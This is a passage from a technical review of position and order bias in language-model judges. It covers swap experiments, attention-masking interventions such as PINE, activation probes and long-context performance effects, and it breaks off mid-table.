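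Written descriptions don't tire the palate. Houston, Sherman and Baker (1989), in *The Influence of Unique Features and Direction of Comparison on Preferences*, had people read about two options in turn and then choose one. The options in each pair had either the same drawbacks but different attractions, or the same attractions but different drawbacks. People tended to choose the second option when the attractions differed and the first when the drawbacks differed.

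Houston and his colleagues favoured the explanation that people compare the second option with the first, starting from the second's distinctive features. Shared features cancel out, and the second option's distinctive features count for more than the first's. Distinctive good features therefore help the second option, and distinctive bad ones hurt it. Failing to read one of the descriptions would not naturally produce this pattern, because someone who read only the second description would see both its good and its bad features and would have no reason to treat the shared ones differently.

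This resembles pairwise judging in one respect, because people read the second description with the first already in mind. It also shows why an experiment can find no average order effect even when order matters. If half the pairs differ in their good features and half in their bad ones, people may favor the second option in one half and the first in the other, and the two effects can cancel out.

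Psychologists have studied a similar reversal in simple sensory judgments since the nineteenth century, under the name of time-order error. A listener hears two tones of equal loudness, one after the other, and tends to call one of them louder because of its place in the sequence. Hellström (1979), in *Time Errors and Differential Sensation Weighting*, explained such errors by giving the two tones different weights. Leaving out a scaling factor and any constant preference for one place, his model says

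perceived difference = s(1) × (first − reference) − s(2) × (second − reference)

Here s(1) and s(2) are the weights, and the reference is the level of loudness that the listener has come to expect. Suppose the weights are 0.8 and 1, and the reference is 50 on a scale of loudness. If both tones are at 60, the result is 8 − 10 = −2, so the second seems louder. If both are at 40, the result is −8 + 10 = 2, so the first seems louder. The second tone tends to have the larger weight when the gap between the tones is long, and the first when the gap is very short.

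The graded version of the examination hypothesis has the same form, with a separate weight for each candidate's score. But the listener's weights need not measure attention. The memory of the first tone may have drifted towards the usual level by the time the second arrives, which would reduce the first tone's weight even if the listener had attended to both equally. A judge whose order effect reverses between two good answers and two bad ones would resemble these listeners, but the reversal alone would not show that it had paid less attention to one answer than the other.

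## Experiments that swap the order of candidates

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could change its verdict when two answers swapped positions. Other researchers then ran the same kind of test on more judges and tasks. Their results bear on all four predictions of missed examination: the judge favours a fixed position, the effect does not depend on how good the candidates are, errors persist when one candidate is much better, and the effect is larger in longer lists.

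### Fifteen judges on two benchmarks

Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families on 22 tasks, 8 from MT-Bench and 14 from DevBench, a benchmark of software development. Each judge compared 30 models' answers with Vicuna-13B's on MT-Bench, and 10 models' answers with human ones on DevBench, always in both orders. That makes 7,040 verdicts per judge and 105,600 in all. (The paper's abstract gives a total of over 150,000, its methods section over 100,000.)

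To separate the effect of order from random sampling, Shi and colleagues ran some prompts three times and recorded the share of runs that gave the most common answer. They call this repetition stability, and most judges scored above 0.85. Tossing a coin three times would give 0.75 on average, so these scores are less impressive than they sound. If a judge's stability over three runs is s, two runs of the same prompt will give different verdicts at most 2(1 − s) of the time. We can compare this limit with the share of pairs on which a swap changed the verdict, which is one minus the judge's position consistency.

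| Judge on MT-Bench | Changed by repetition, at most | Changed by a swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 6% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8% | 30% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 22% | 43% |

For these judges, chance explains at most about half of the changes, and usually much less. The comparison is useless for Llama 3.1 8B because its stability was 0.75 and a quarter of its replies were unusable.

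Noise is greatest when the answers are close. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. The paired answers were almost equally good, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair, but the median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. When the judges were set to choose the most probable word, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan reports randomising the order across trials, so some of this noise may be an order effect.

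Shi and colleagues also had four judges pick the best of three answers in three rotated orders. GPT-4o chose the same winner in every order for 68% of these lists, compared with 76% of pairs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 34% and 70%. If judges fail to examine some answers, order should have a larger effect in longer lists, but these results only weakly support that explanation. Consistency requires the same choice in three orders for a list but only two for a pair, so a judge choosing at random would be consistent on half of the pairs and only a ninth of the lists. The lists also contained answers from different models than the pairs did.

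### The quality gap

In the same experiments, Shi and colleagues found that verdicts stayed the same after the swap more often when one model was clearly better than the other. This held for every judge and on both benchmarks, and it is their strongest result about when order matters. But they calculated the gap in quality between the models from the verdicts they were trying to explain. They measured it as the distance of each model's win rate from one half, counting a tie or an inconsistent pair as half a win.

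Part of the link is therefore arithmetic. Suppose a judge is inconsistent on 40% of a model's pairs. If the model wins all the others, its win rate is 60% plus half of 40%, or 80%, and its gap is 0.3, the largest possible at that level of consistency.

Some evidence is less circular. Comparisons on which many judges disagreed with one another were also more prone to order effects, and agreement between judges measures difficulty without depending on any one judge's swaps. Shi and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which conflicting verdicts became rarer as the difference between the answers' scores grew. The finding is probably real, but weaker than their own data suggest.

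Swap experiments do not yet distinguish missed examination from a constant shift, which differ clearly only for very lopsided pairs. If a judge picked the first answer regardless in a fifth of its prompts, as in the earlier example, even a vastly better model would get only half-wins on a fifth of its pairs, so its win rate could not exceed 90%. If a model won 98% by the same count, the judge could be picking the first answer regardless in at most 4% of prompts. This check requires a few opponents that are much better or worse than the baseline, but no outside measure of quality.

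Length mattered little. Shi and colleagues entered the lengths of the question, the answers and the whole prompt into a regression, along with the judge, the task and the quality gap. Answer length slightly helped predict which position a judge favoured, but no measure of length helped predict how consistent the judge was. If judges were losing track of one answer because they had too much to read, longer prompts should have made them less consistent. However, the test covers only the range of lengths found in ordinary benchmark answers, and the researchers did not vary length deliberately.

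### Which place benefits

Which position a judge favours depends on the model and the task. Shi and colleagues scored this preference from −1 (always picks the first answer) to +1 (always picks the second). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.01 on MT-Bench and 0.22 on DevBench, while Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 0.30 and −0.05. Each benchmark has its own prompt, so the prompt format could explain the differences between benchmarks.

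In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave 12 judges the same prompts and had them compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with each pair shown in both orders. The judges assessed each pair on five criteria, including relevance, safety and overall quality, and could declare a tie on any of them.

| Judge | First place won in both orders | Second place won in both orders | Verdict unchanged |
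|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Average of all 12 | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% |

The remaining 16% of verdicts moved between a tie and a winner. The average preference for first place comes mostly from smaller and older models, and GPT-5 slightly favours second place. Mikhailov and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so some of the changes are noise, but noise alone would not favour first place by more than three to one. The consistency figures are not comparable with those of Shi and colleagues, because a judge that declares a tie in both orders counts as consistent and ties were common. Human annotators called 94.6% of the safety comparisons ties.

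The judges gave all five verdicts in a single reply, which allows another check for missed examination. A judge that missed one of the answers should have favoured the other on every criterion. On a scale where 1 means always choosing the first answer, the average lean towards that answer was 0.20 for relevance but only 0.06 for naturalness, although the annotators had declared about as many ties on relevance as on naturalness. A judge seems unlikely to overlook an answer when assessing its relevance but take it into account, in the same reply, when assessing its naturalness.

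GPT-4o-mini clearly favours the first position here, but it favours the second on the summaries in SummEval. *BayesJudge*, which ran the model without random sampling, classes 329 of its SummEval comparisons as biased. In 273 of these, the model picked the later summary in both orders, and in 27 it picked the earlier one. The two experiments differ in material, language and output format, which is a single letter for SummEval and verdicts on five criteria in the other experiment. Any of these differences could explain the reversal.

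Yagubyan's experiment does not clearly support the lean towards first place, because GPT-4o-mini may have been favouring its own responses. It gave response A the majority on 21 of 29 questions, but it had written every response A, and GPT-4o had written every response B. Mikhailov and colleagues measured a self-preference of 10 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini. If Yagubyan did randomise the order across trials, a majority for A cannot measure a preference for first place. The evidence for the reversal therefore comes from the other two experiments, which both swapped every pair.

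The swap experiments contradict the idea that a judge always neglects the same position because of how it reads a prompt. A judge can still consistently favor one position within a task, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did on SummEval.

### Good candidates and poor ones

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, found that the direction of the order effect can depend on how good the candidates are. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on two tasks, choosing the strongest résumé and the best wall colour for a child's room. For each task they prepared candidates in four tiers of quality, and they tested for order effects only between candidates from the same tier. To check the tiers, they confirmed that the models usually preferred candidates from the tier above.

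All three models favoured the first of two good candidates and the second of two poor ones, but they switched at different quality tiers. With colours, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first candidate in the top two tiers, Claude 3 Haiku only in the top tier, and Llama 3 8B in the top three. With résumés, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku favoured the first candidate only in the top tier, and Llama 3 8B in the top two.

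This contradicts the second prediction of missed examination, that only a candidate's position matters, not its quality. It also contradicts an order-shift model with a single constant for each judge, because the constant's sign would have to change from tier to tier. It may also explain GPT-4o-mini's reversal between studies. SummEval dates from 2021, so its summaries come from older systems and the judge may rate them as poor, whereas most of the answers in the multilingual benchmark come from more recent chatbots. No one has tested this explanation.

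The size of the effect in these experiments is a poor guide to its size in ordinary judging, because Yin and colleagues deliberately chose pairs in which neither candidate won consistently. When the models always output the most probable word, they picked the same position at least 98% of the time for every pair of colours. Each model also saw few distinct pairs, with one pair of colours per tier, repeated 50 times in each order, and 16 pairs of résumés with different names attached. Repetition measures a model's response to one pair precisely, but it doesn't show how the model would treat other pairs of similar quality.

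Yin and colleagues tested whether the models were indifferent and used position only to break ties. They raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model sample less probable words more often. Pooled over both orders, the models then significantly preferred one colour in eight of the twelve pairs. The order-shift model shows how a real preference can disappear at temperature zero. Suppose one colour is better by 0.1 in log-odds and first place adds 0.4. The better colour wins 62% of the time when it comes first and 43% when it comes second, so it wins slightly more than half of the comparisons overall. At temperature zero, however, the judge always gives the more probable answer, so it picks whichever colour comes first.

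With a constant shift, such a judge changes its verdict on exactly those pairs whose gap is smaller than the shift. This is a simple explanation for why a verdict is less likely to change when the quality gap is large. Preferences unrelated to quality can also create a gap. In the résumé task, order effects were weaker where a model strongly preferred certain names. For instance, Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 trials.

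### Could the judge be stopping early?

The cascade model offers another explanation for why the judge favours the first of two good candidates but the second of two poor ones. If the judge accepts a good first colour 80% of the time and a poor one 30% of the time, and otherwise moves on, then the first of two equally good colours wins 80% of the time and the first of two equally poor ones only 30%, which reproduces the pattern in pairs.

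Choices among three candidates are harder to explain this way. If the candidates are equally good and the judge takes the third when it has rejected the others, the probabilities are

P(first) = r

P(second) = (1 − r) × r

P(third) = (1 − r)²

In a cascade where the judge's standard stays fixed, the middle candidate can win at most 25% of the time and always wins less often than the first. Yet at temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini chose the middle colour every time in the second-lowest tier, and Claude 3 Haiku chose it 83% of the time in the lowest. A cascade could produce this only if the judge rejected the first colour and then lowered its standard so far that it accepted almost anything.

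Llama 3 8B's choices are hard to reconcile even with that version. In the second-highest tier, it chose the first colour half the time, the last colour half the time and never the middle one. A judge that stops early decides whether to accept the first colour without considering the others, so at temperature zero it should make the same decision whenever a given colour comes first. Each of the three colours comes first in two of the six possible orders, so the share of first-place wins should be 0, one third, two thirds or 1. A share of one half means that the order of the later colours affected whether the first one won. This argument assumes that the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, but Yin and colleagues observed occasional variation.

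The graded reading of the hypothesis explains these results somewhat better, since a small weight helps a poor candidate. GPT-4o-mini chose the first of three good colours, the middle of three poor ones and the second of two poor ones, as it should if it gives the first place the largest weight and the middle place the smallest. But these weights were chosen after seeing the results, and Llama 3 8B, which showed no preference for the middle among poor candidates, would need different weights.

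Yin and colleagues propose a similar account, in which a model compares each option with a standard it learned in training and exaggerates the difference. They acknowledge that it's unclear how this would explain a preference for the middle. Neither account requires the model to have overlooked anything.

### How earlier passages change later scores

Order can also matter when a judge scores every item instead of choosing one. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked four models to score batches of passages from 0 to 3 for their relevance to a search query. Each batch ended with 4 or 8 passages that people had rated 2. Chen and colleagues kept these the same and changed only the 4 or 8 passages before them, which people had rated either 3 or 0.

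GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B gave the final passages lower scores after highly relevant passages than after irrelevant ones. With four passages in each part, GPT-4 did so on nine of the ten queries. Earlier research found the same tendency, called threshold priming, in people assessing search results. Llama 2 70B followed the pattern in the shortest batches, showed no difference in the middle-sized ones and reversed it in the longest, although the reversal was barely significant.

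The position-based model can't explain this, because the final passages stayed in the same places. The cascade model predicts less interest in later items when the earlier ones are good. But the judges had to score every passage, and there is no obvious reason why skimming a relevant passage should lower its score instead of making it less accurate. Contrast with the earlier passages is a more natural explanation. Repeating the experiment with irrelevant passages at the end would help separate the two explanations. If good earlier passages made a judge read carelessly, it should score some of the irrelevant ones too high, whereas contrast should keep their scores low.

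### Labels, rubrics and forced answers

Most swap tests switch the candidates but leave the labels in place. In the SummEval prompt, for example, the first summary is always Assistant A, so a judge that prefers the letter A looks exactly like a judge that prefers the first position. To separate the two preferences, an experimenter has to show each candidate in each position under each letter, which takes four prompts per pair instead of two.

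The choice of labels can greatly affect how often a model changes its verdict when the answers are swapped. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, ran Qwen3 8B on JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs that includes many technical questions. After a swap, the model changed its verdict on 51% of pairs when the answers were called X and Y, 70% when they were called A and B, and 78% when they were called 1 and 2. The rate of order effects therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, though these results don't show that the model prefers a particular letter or number.

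Order effects can occur even when the judge sees only one answer. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, asked six open-weight judges to score single texts using a rubric that lists what each score means. They rearranged the list so that every score appeared equally often in every place. A judge influenced only by the text would then choose each of the five places 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma 3 27B chose the first place 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%, while GPT-OSS 20B chose them 27.8% and 16.8%. Across the judges, changing the order of the rubric changed which candidate scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts. When a judge assessed several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affected the scores.

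In this setting the judge has no second answer to neglect. It might neglect some lines of the rubric, but these are short and the judge has to choose among them. Some of the apparent bias between candidates may therefore be a more general bias in choosing from any list.

How a researcher obtains the verdict also matters. One method is to let the judge write a reply and extract the verdict from the text. Another, which takes less compute, is to compare the labels' probabilities as the first token of the reply and take the more probable label, even if the model was about to write something else. Villuri and colleagues compared the two methods on five small open-weight judges. Their prompt asked for a single character, but on JudgeBench the three Qwen3 judges would have begun with an explanation instead on 12% to 49% of pairs, depending on the model and the labels.

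On 924 pairs where the judge did not start with a verdict, the forced reading produced a different winner after the swap 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge could finish its reply. Over a whole test, the largest difference was 22 percentage points, from 51% to 73%. Accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of the ten tests, so someone who checked only accuracy would probably not notice the problem.

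In 827 of the 829 pairs where swapping the order changed the winner under the forced reading, the first answer won both times. This matches the missed-examination formula, in which the judge picks the first answer in a share of cases whatever its quality. But the model had processed both answers, and the researchers had taken a verdict before it produced one. Taking the verdict early could also cause a floor of errors on easy pairs, so a test for missed examination should let the judge finish its reply.

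Even when the first token is a proper label, it may not match the model's final choice. In 5.5% of the Qwen3 4B replies that Villuri and colleagues checked, the reply began with one label, but the reasoning that followed ended in favor of the other.

### What a swap can establish

If verdicts change more often after a swap than when the same prompt is repeated, order is the cause. But "order" covers several things, including the sequence in which the model encodes the answers, how far each answer is from the verdict and, in most prompts, which label each answer has. A judge might overlook the second answer, process both but favour the first because of its position, or prefer the letter A. All three could produce the same verdicts. Varying the labels, the quality of the candidates and the length of the list can rule out particular explanations, as the three-colour choices do for a simple cascade,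 but the verdicts still don't show what the model did with each answer.

The judge's explanation doesn't help much either in showing whether it neglected an answer. Mikhailov and colleagues asked people to read judges' written reasons without seeing the answers and to say which verdict each one supported. When a verdict disagreed with the human preference, the readers matched 87% of the explanations to the judge's verdict and 2% to the human preference. A judge whose verdict changes after a swap may well give a convincing reason both times. To find out whether it neglected an answer, researchers have to change how the model processes the prompt while keeping the wording and order fixed.

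## Experiments on attention, masking and input length

If uneven attention is a judge's equivalent of failing to examine an answer, then changing how the judge attends to the answers should change the order effect. These experiments require models with public weights, so most of the judges tested are smaller or older than the strongest ones.

### Where order enters the calculation

Most operations in a transformer ignore order. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, point out that the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, give the same result wherever a token stands, as do the normalisation steps and the calculations that prepare tokens for attention. Order enters only through the causal mask and the position encoding. The mask lets the second answer draw on the first but not the reverse. Position encoding makes match scores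 depend on distance, and the first answer is farther from the verdict than the second.

The mask can give the first answer more influence even if the verdict attends to both answers equally. Suppose answer A comes first, and in one layer the tokens of answer B take 30% of their content from A. In the next layer, the verdict takes half its content from each answer. A then supplies 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65% of the verdict's content, and B supplies 35%. A real model has dozens of layers and carries each token's old vector forward, so the shares are much harder to calculate.

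Position encoding may have the opposite effect to the mask. The common rotary method tends to reduce attention as distance grows, which would favour the answer closer to the verdict. Wang and colleagues suggest that the mask generally favours distant content while rotary encoding favours nearby content. The two effects could partly cancel, and the balance could differ between models.

None of this yet supports the graded reading. Every order effect in a transformer depends on attention, even one that comes from a learned preference for the first answer, because the model needs attention to identify which answer is first. The graded reading is the narrower claim that one answer counts for less because the judge gives it less attention.

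### The same design, different directions

Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen judges on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. They put the better answer first in every pair, then second. The difference in a judge's accuracy between the two orders measures its bias towards the first answer.

Llama 3 70B favoured the first answer on reasoning pairs: it was right on 87.8% when the better answer came first and 80.3% when it came second. On a set of difficult chat pairs, it favoured the second answer, and the figures were 52.0% and 62.1%. Llama 3 8B, Qwen1.5 7B and Qwen1.5 32B showed the same reversal, but the larger Qwen1.5 models favoured the first answer on both sets. Because the mask, position encoding and wording of the instructions were the same for both kinds of pair, the results suggest that a transformer's design makes order effects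 possible but doesn't determine which position benefits.

RewardBench also contains some of the easy pairs needed to test for missed examination. With the answers in random order, Llama 3 70B made no mistakes on three of the chat subsets, two of which contain roughly 100 pairs each. A judge that failed to compare the answers in a fifth of its prompts would have got about a tenth of those pairs wrong, or around 20 in the two larger subsets. Yet Llama 3 70B changed its verdict on 16% of the difficult chat pairs when the answers were swapped. Order effects that appear on hard pairs but not on easy ones fit a shift much better than missed examinations. The test is less informative for weaker judges, whose mistakes on easy pairs could come from either lapses or poor judgment.

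### Making the calculation symmetrical

Wang and colleagues then changed both sources of order dependence with a method called PINE (position-invariant inference), which requires no retraining. PINE lets the tokens of each answer attend to the other answer, but keeps the causal mask within each answer to preserve word order. The model therefore encodes each answer using information about the other.

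PINE also assigns new positions. When the model updates the tokens of answer A, it treats A as the later answer and B as the earlier one, and it does the reverse when it updates B. For each token after the two answers, including the verdict, PINE calculates an importance score for each answer:

importance of A = (total attention weight on A, ignoring position) ÷ (number of tokens in A)

The more important answer gets the closer position. Dividing by length matters because in pilot tests, using the total without this division replaced the position bias with a length bias.

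The proof that this works is by induction on the layers. The vectors that enter the first layer do not depend on the order of the answers. If the vectors entering a layer do not depend on the order, then neither do the importance scores, the new positions or the mask, and so the vectors leaving the layer do not depend on it either. The verdict is therefore the same in both orders. The proof requires both changes to be made in every layer and for every token.

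PINE also treats each answer and its label as a single block of text. If an experimenter swaps two answers but leaves the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" in place, each block pairs a label with the other answer, so PINE does not remove a preference for a letter.

Wang and colleagues report that PINE made most judges more accurate, especially on the reasoning pairs. For Llama 3 70B, accuracy there rose from 78.9% with randomly ordered answers to 87.6%, slightly above the leaderboard scores of two versions of GPT-4 at the time. But the comparison with random order may exaggerate the gain. A random order shows each pair in one of the two fixed orders, so its accuracy should be close to their average. For several judges it was far lower:

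| Judge, reasoning pairs | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average of the two | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
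| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

Four of these judges were less accurate in random order than in either fixed order, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Compared with the average of the fixed orders, PINE raised accuracy by between 0 and 6 points for five of the six judges and lowered it by about 7 points for Qwen1.5 72B. Across all of RewardBench, PINE gave Llama 3 70B almost no gain over the same average. It also made some judges slightly worse on the difficult chat pairs and the safety pairs. Wang and colleagues inspected the errors and found that judges sometimes answered the user's question instead of comparing the two responses.

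PINE proves that order can affect a verdict only through the mask and the position encoding. It doesn't show that the original judge neglected an answer, because any symmetrical calculation gives the same result in both orders, whether that judge overlooked the second answer or considered both and favoured the first. PINE also doesn't make the judge attend equally to both answers. The verdict may still draw 70% of its content from one answer, as long as it draws the same share from that answer in both orders.

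### Blocking attention between the answers

In a simpler experiment, Wang and colleagues changed only the mask, blocking attention between the two answers without changing their positions. The model therefore encoded each answer without information about the other. If the first answer gains its advantage by influencing how the model encodes the second, this mask should reduce the advantage.

| Judge and pairs | Normal mask, better answer first / second | Attention blocked, better answer first / second |
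|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | 80.3% / 66.0% | 43.7% / 66.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, all pairs | 67.5% / 66.3% | 56.3% / 65.8% |
| Qwen1.5 7B, reasoning | 62.1% / 54.3% | 60.7% / 44.1% |
| Qwen1.5 7B, all pairs | 61.4% / 59.6% | 61.3% / 52.2% |

Blocking the first answer's influence on the second had opposite effects on two judges in the reasoning pairs. Llama 3 8B went from a 14-point lean towards the first answer to a 23-point lean towards the second, which fits the idea that the mask favours the earlier answer and rotary encoding the later one. Qwen1.5 7B's lean towards the first answer grew from about 8 points to 17.

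After the change, the answers still differed in their distance from the verdict and in their labels, and either difference could explain the remaining order effects. Neither model was trained with such a mask, and both became less accurate overall. Even so, the opposite results make it hard to say that the mask generally favours the first answer in judging.

Wang and colleagues also tried two methods that block attention between the answers and give both answers the same positions. These methods removed the order effect, but Llama 3 8B judged only about 56% of the reasoning pairs correctly with them, compared with 73% under PINE. Letting the second answer attend to the first makes the comparison asymmetrical, but it probably also helps the model compare the two.

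### Attention as relevance plus position

Some researchers have tried to separate the attention that a text attracts by its content from the attention it receives because of its place. According to Wang and colleagues, Hsieh and colleagues took this approach in 2024, in *Found in the Middle*, and assumed that the two parts add up. In its simplest form the assumption is

attention(document, place) = relevance(document) + bias(place)

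An examination factor would multiply relevance instead. Suppose a relevant document has a relevance of 0.30 and an irrelevant one 0.05. If a favoured place adds 0.20, moving either document out of that place lowers its attention by 0.20, and an irrelevant document can receive a lot of attention just because of its place. If the less favoured place instead halves attention, the relevant document loses 0.15 and the irrelevant one only 0.025. Correcting for position would therefore mean subtracting an additive bias but dividing by an examination factor.

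In a transformer, whether a position effect is additive or multiplicative depends on where one measures it. The model exponentiates match scores to get weights, then scales the weights to add up to one. Adding 0.7 to a token's match score roughly doubles its weight before scaling, so a position term added to the scores multiplies the weights. Similarly, in the earlier analysis of verdicts, a factor for each place became a constant in the log-odds.

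On either scale, attention depends on both a document's content and its position. The examination probability in the position-based model depends only on position, so an attention weight cannot simply replace it.

### Does attention measure use?

An attention weight may also be a poor measure of how much the judge uses an answer. Later layers can cancel what a token contributed, and the token's content can reach the output through other tokens. The vectors being weighted also differ in length, so a weight of 0.7 on a vector of length 1 contributes less than a weight of 0.3 on a vector of length 4.

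Another difficulty is that the verdict may form before the last layers. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied 41 open-weight judges by copying activations, the vectors inside the model, from one run of a judge into another at different depths and checking whether the verdict changed. In the typical judge, copying first reliably changed the verdict 58% of the way through the layers, but the verdict only became readable from the activations at about 91%. The first figure is approximate because they tested only ten depths on a small sample. Still, the results suggest that attention in the last layers may be weak evidence of how the judge reached its verdict.

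Researchers can address this objection by changing attention as well as observing it. If switching off part of the attention changes the verdict on the same prompt, that part affected the verdict, whatever its weights were. The objection therefore counts much less against conclusions drawn from interventions than against those drawn from observed weights.

Mukherjee and Sitaram intervened in this way on attention heads, the units within a layer that each score matches in their own way. They ranked the heads by their effect on position bias and switched off the highest-ranked ones. This reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% when they switched off heads at random. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark also reduced the bias on other benchmarks by 51%, so the selection did not just fit one set of pairs.

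This is the most direct evidence that particular parts of a pairwise judge's attention cause some of its position bias, but it doesn't show that the judge attends less to one answer. Switching off a head could reduce the bias because the head gave the second answer little weight, or because it weighted both answers equally but passed on information about which came first. To separate these cases, a researcher would have to equalise the head's weights on the two answers, leave its other functions unchanged, and see whether the order effect disappears.

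Removing the top heads also left between about half and two thirds of the bias in place. In a related analysis, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that 82% of the biased effect they measured reached the verdict indirectly, through later parts of the model. The feed-forward layers carried more of this indirect effect than attention did. A feed-forward layer processes one token at a time and cannot retrieve information from either answer, so part of the bias must depend on how the model processes information that attention has already gathered.

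They also tested a standard method that uses recorded activations to measure how much each component adds directly to the verdict's score. Its ranking of components had a correlation of only 0.31 with the ranking from removing components one at a time. The method doesn't use attention weights, but the result is a reason not to assume that a convenient measurement captures influence.

Influence can also be measured by leaving material out. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models several pieces of conflicting evidence. They estimated how much each piece contributed to the response by removing different pieces and using a separate model to measure how probable the response remained. When Llama 3.1 8B summarised documents about different people or things with the same name, the first piece contributed 69% on average,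 whereas an equal share would have been roughly 34%, with about three pieces per question. A judge might use two answers more evenly than a model uses documents it is summarising, but the same method would work on verdicts and would avoid assuming that attention and influence are the same.

### Predicting a flip

For four small judges, Shaik and colleagues recorded the activation just before the verdict and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from it whether the verdict would change when the answers were swapped. The probe's input included nothing from the swapped run.

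The probe's score is how often it gave a higher risk to a pair that flipped than to one that did not, so chance would give 0.5. On JudgeBench, the scores ranged from 0.621 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.850 for Qwen3 8B. The same kind of probe, trained only on JudgeBench, scored between 0.685 and 0.853 on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, it also scored 0.062 to 0.113 higher than a predictor that combined the judge's stated confidence, the scores of the two labels, the answers' lengths and the judge's original choice.

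Shaik and colleagues claim only that activations predict flips. They explicitly don't claim that the judge uses the information the probe detects. Missed examination isn't needed to explain the prediction. Under the order-shift model, a judge that always gives its more probable verdict flips on the pairs it finds close, so any information about closeness in the activations would help the probe. The label scores should capture some of that closeness, but may not capture all of it.

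Activations can also contain information that the verdict does not reflect. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained probes to identify the answer people preferred in LLMBar, a benchmark whose adversarial part pairs a good answer with a worse one that looks better. The verdicts of 50 judges, averaged over both orders, were right 45.6% of the time, while the probes were right 84.6% of the time. With length, formatting and other surface features removed, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with about 51% when the researchers shuffled the training labels.

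A wrong verdict is therefore poor evidence that the judge failed to take in the answers. But a probe's success doesn't show that the judge took in both answers, because the probe might have detected flaws in just one. These mistakes also come mainly from misleading appearances, and averaging over both orders had already removed any constant preference for a position.

Changing the activations would be a stronger test than reading them. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, did this for seven biases other than position, such as a judge's tendency to change its score when a note claims that most reviewers liked the answer. Adding a certain direction to the activations reproduced the biased scores on unaltered answers, and subtracting it restored fair scores on altered ones. Random directions of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. The judges scored one answer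 at a time, so the experiment shows that a judge can be biased even when there is no competing answer for it to overlook.

### What happens in long inputs

A model may also fail to examine material because it loses track of it in a long prompt. The best-known evidence comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024), in which models answered questions from a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. They tended to do better when that document was near the beginning or end of the set than when it was in the middle.

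Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the task with Llama 3 70B, using 10 and 20 documents, and again found better results at the two ends. Blocking attention between documents generally reduced accuracy most for documents near the beginning. This is their main reason for thinking that the mask favours distant content. PINE was 1.2 points more accurate than ordinary processing with 10 documents and 2.0 points less accurate with 20.

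These results come from question answering and are hard to turn into a prediction for judges, partly because a pair of answers has no middle. With three candidates, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku often chose the middle colour when all three were poor. If judges neglect the middle of a list, as these results might suggest, that neglect could produce this choice only by making a poor candidate look better, which the graded reading allows. Position effects in question answering also appear as a loss of accuracy, because there is a correct document to find, whereas a judge's order effect is a preference that can occur even when the two answers are equally good.

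Models can struggle with long prompts for reasons other than failing to find the relevant text. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming and inserted up to about 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the necessary information and the question. They separately checked whether the model could repeat the information and the question word for word. Across their experiments, performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve everything they needed.

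At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could repeat the material exactly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, about as many as with short prompts, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. A model can therefore recite a text without using it as well as it would in a short prompt. So even if a judge model repeated both answers perfectly, that wouldn't show that it weighs them equally.

Du and colleagues then replaced the irrelevant text with blank spaces to remove the distraction, but performance still dropped. Next they masked the irrelevant tokens, so the model could attend only to the necessary information and the question. At 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy fell by 7.9 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and task.

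| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no added tokens | Change at 3,750 masked tokens | Change at 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
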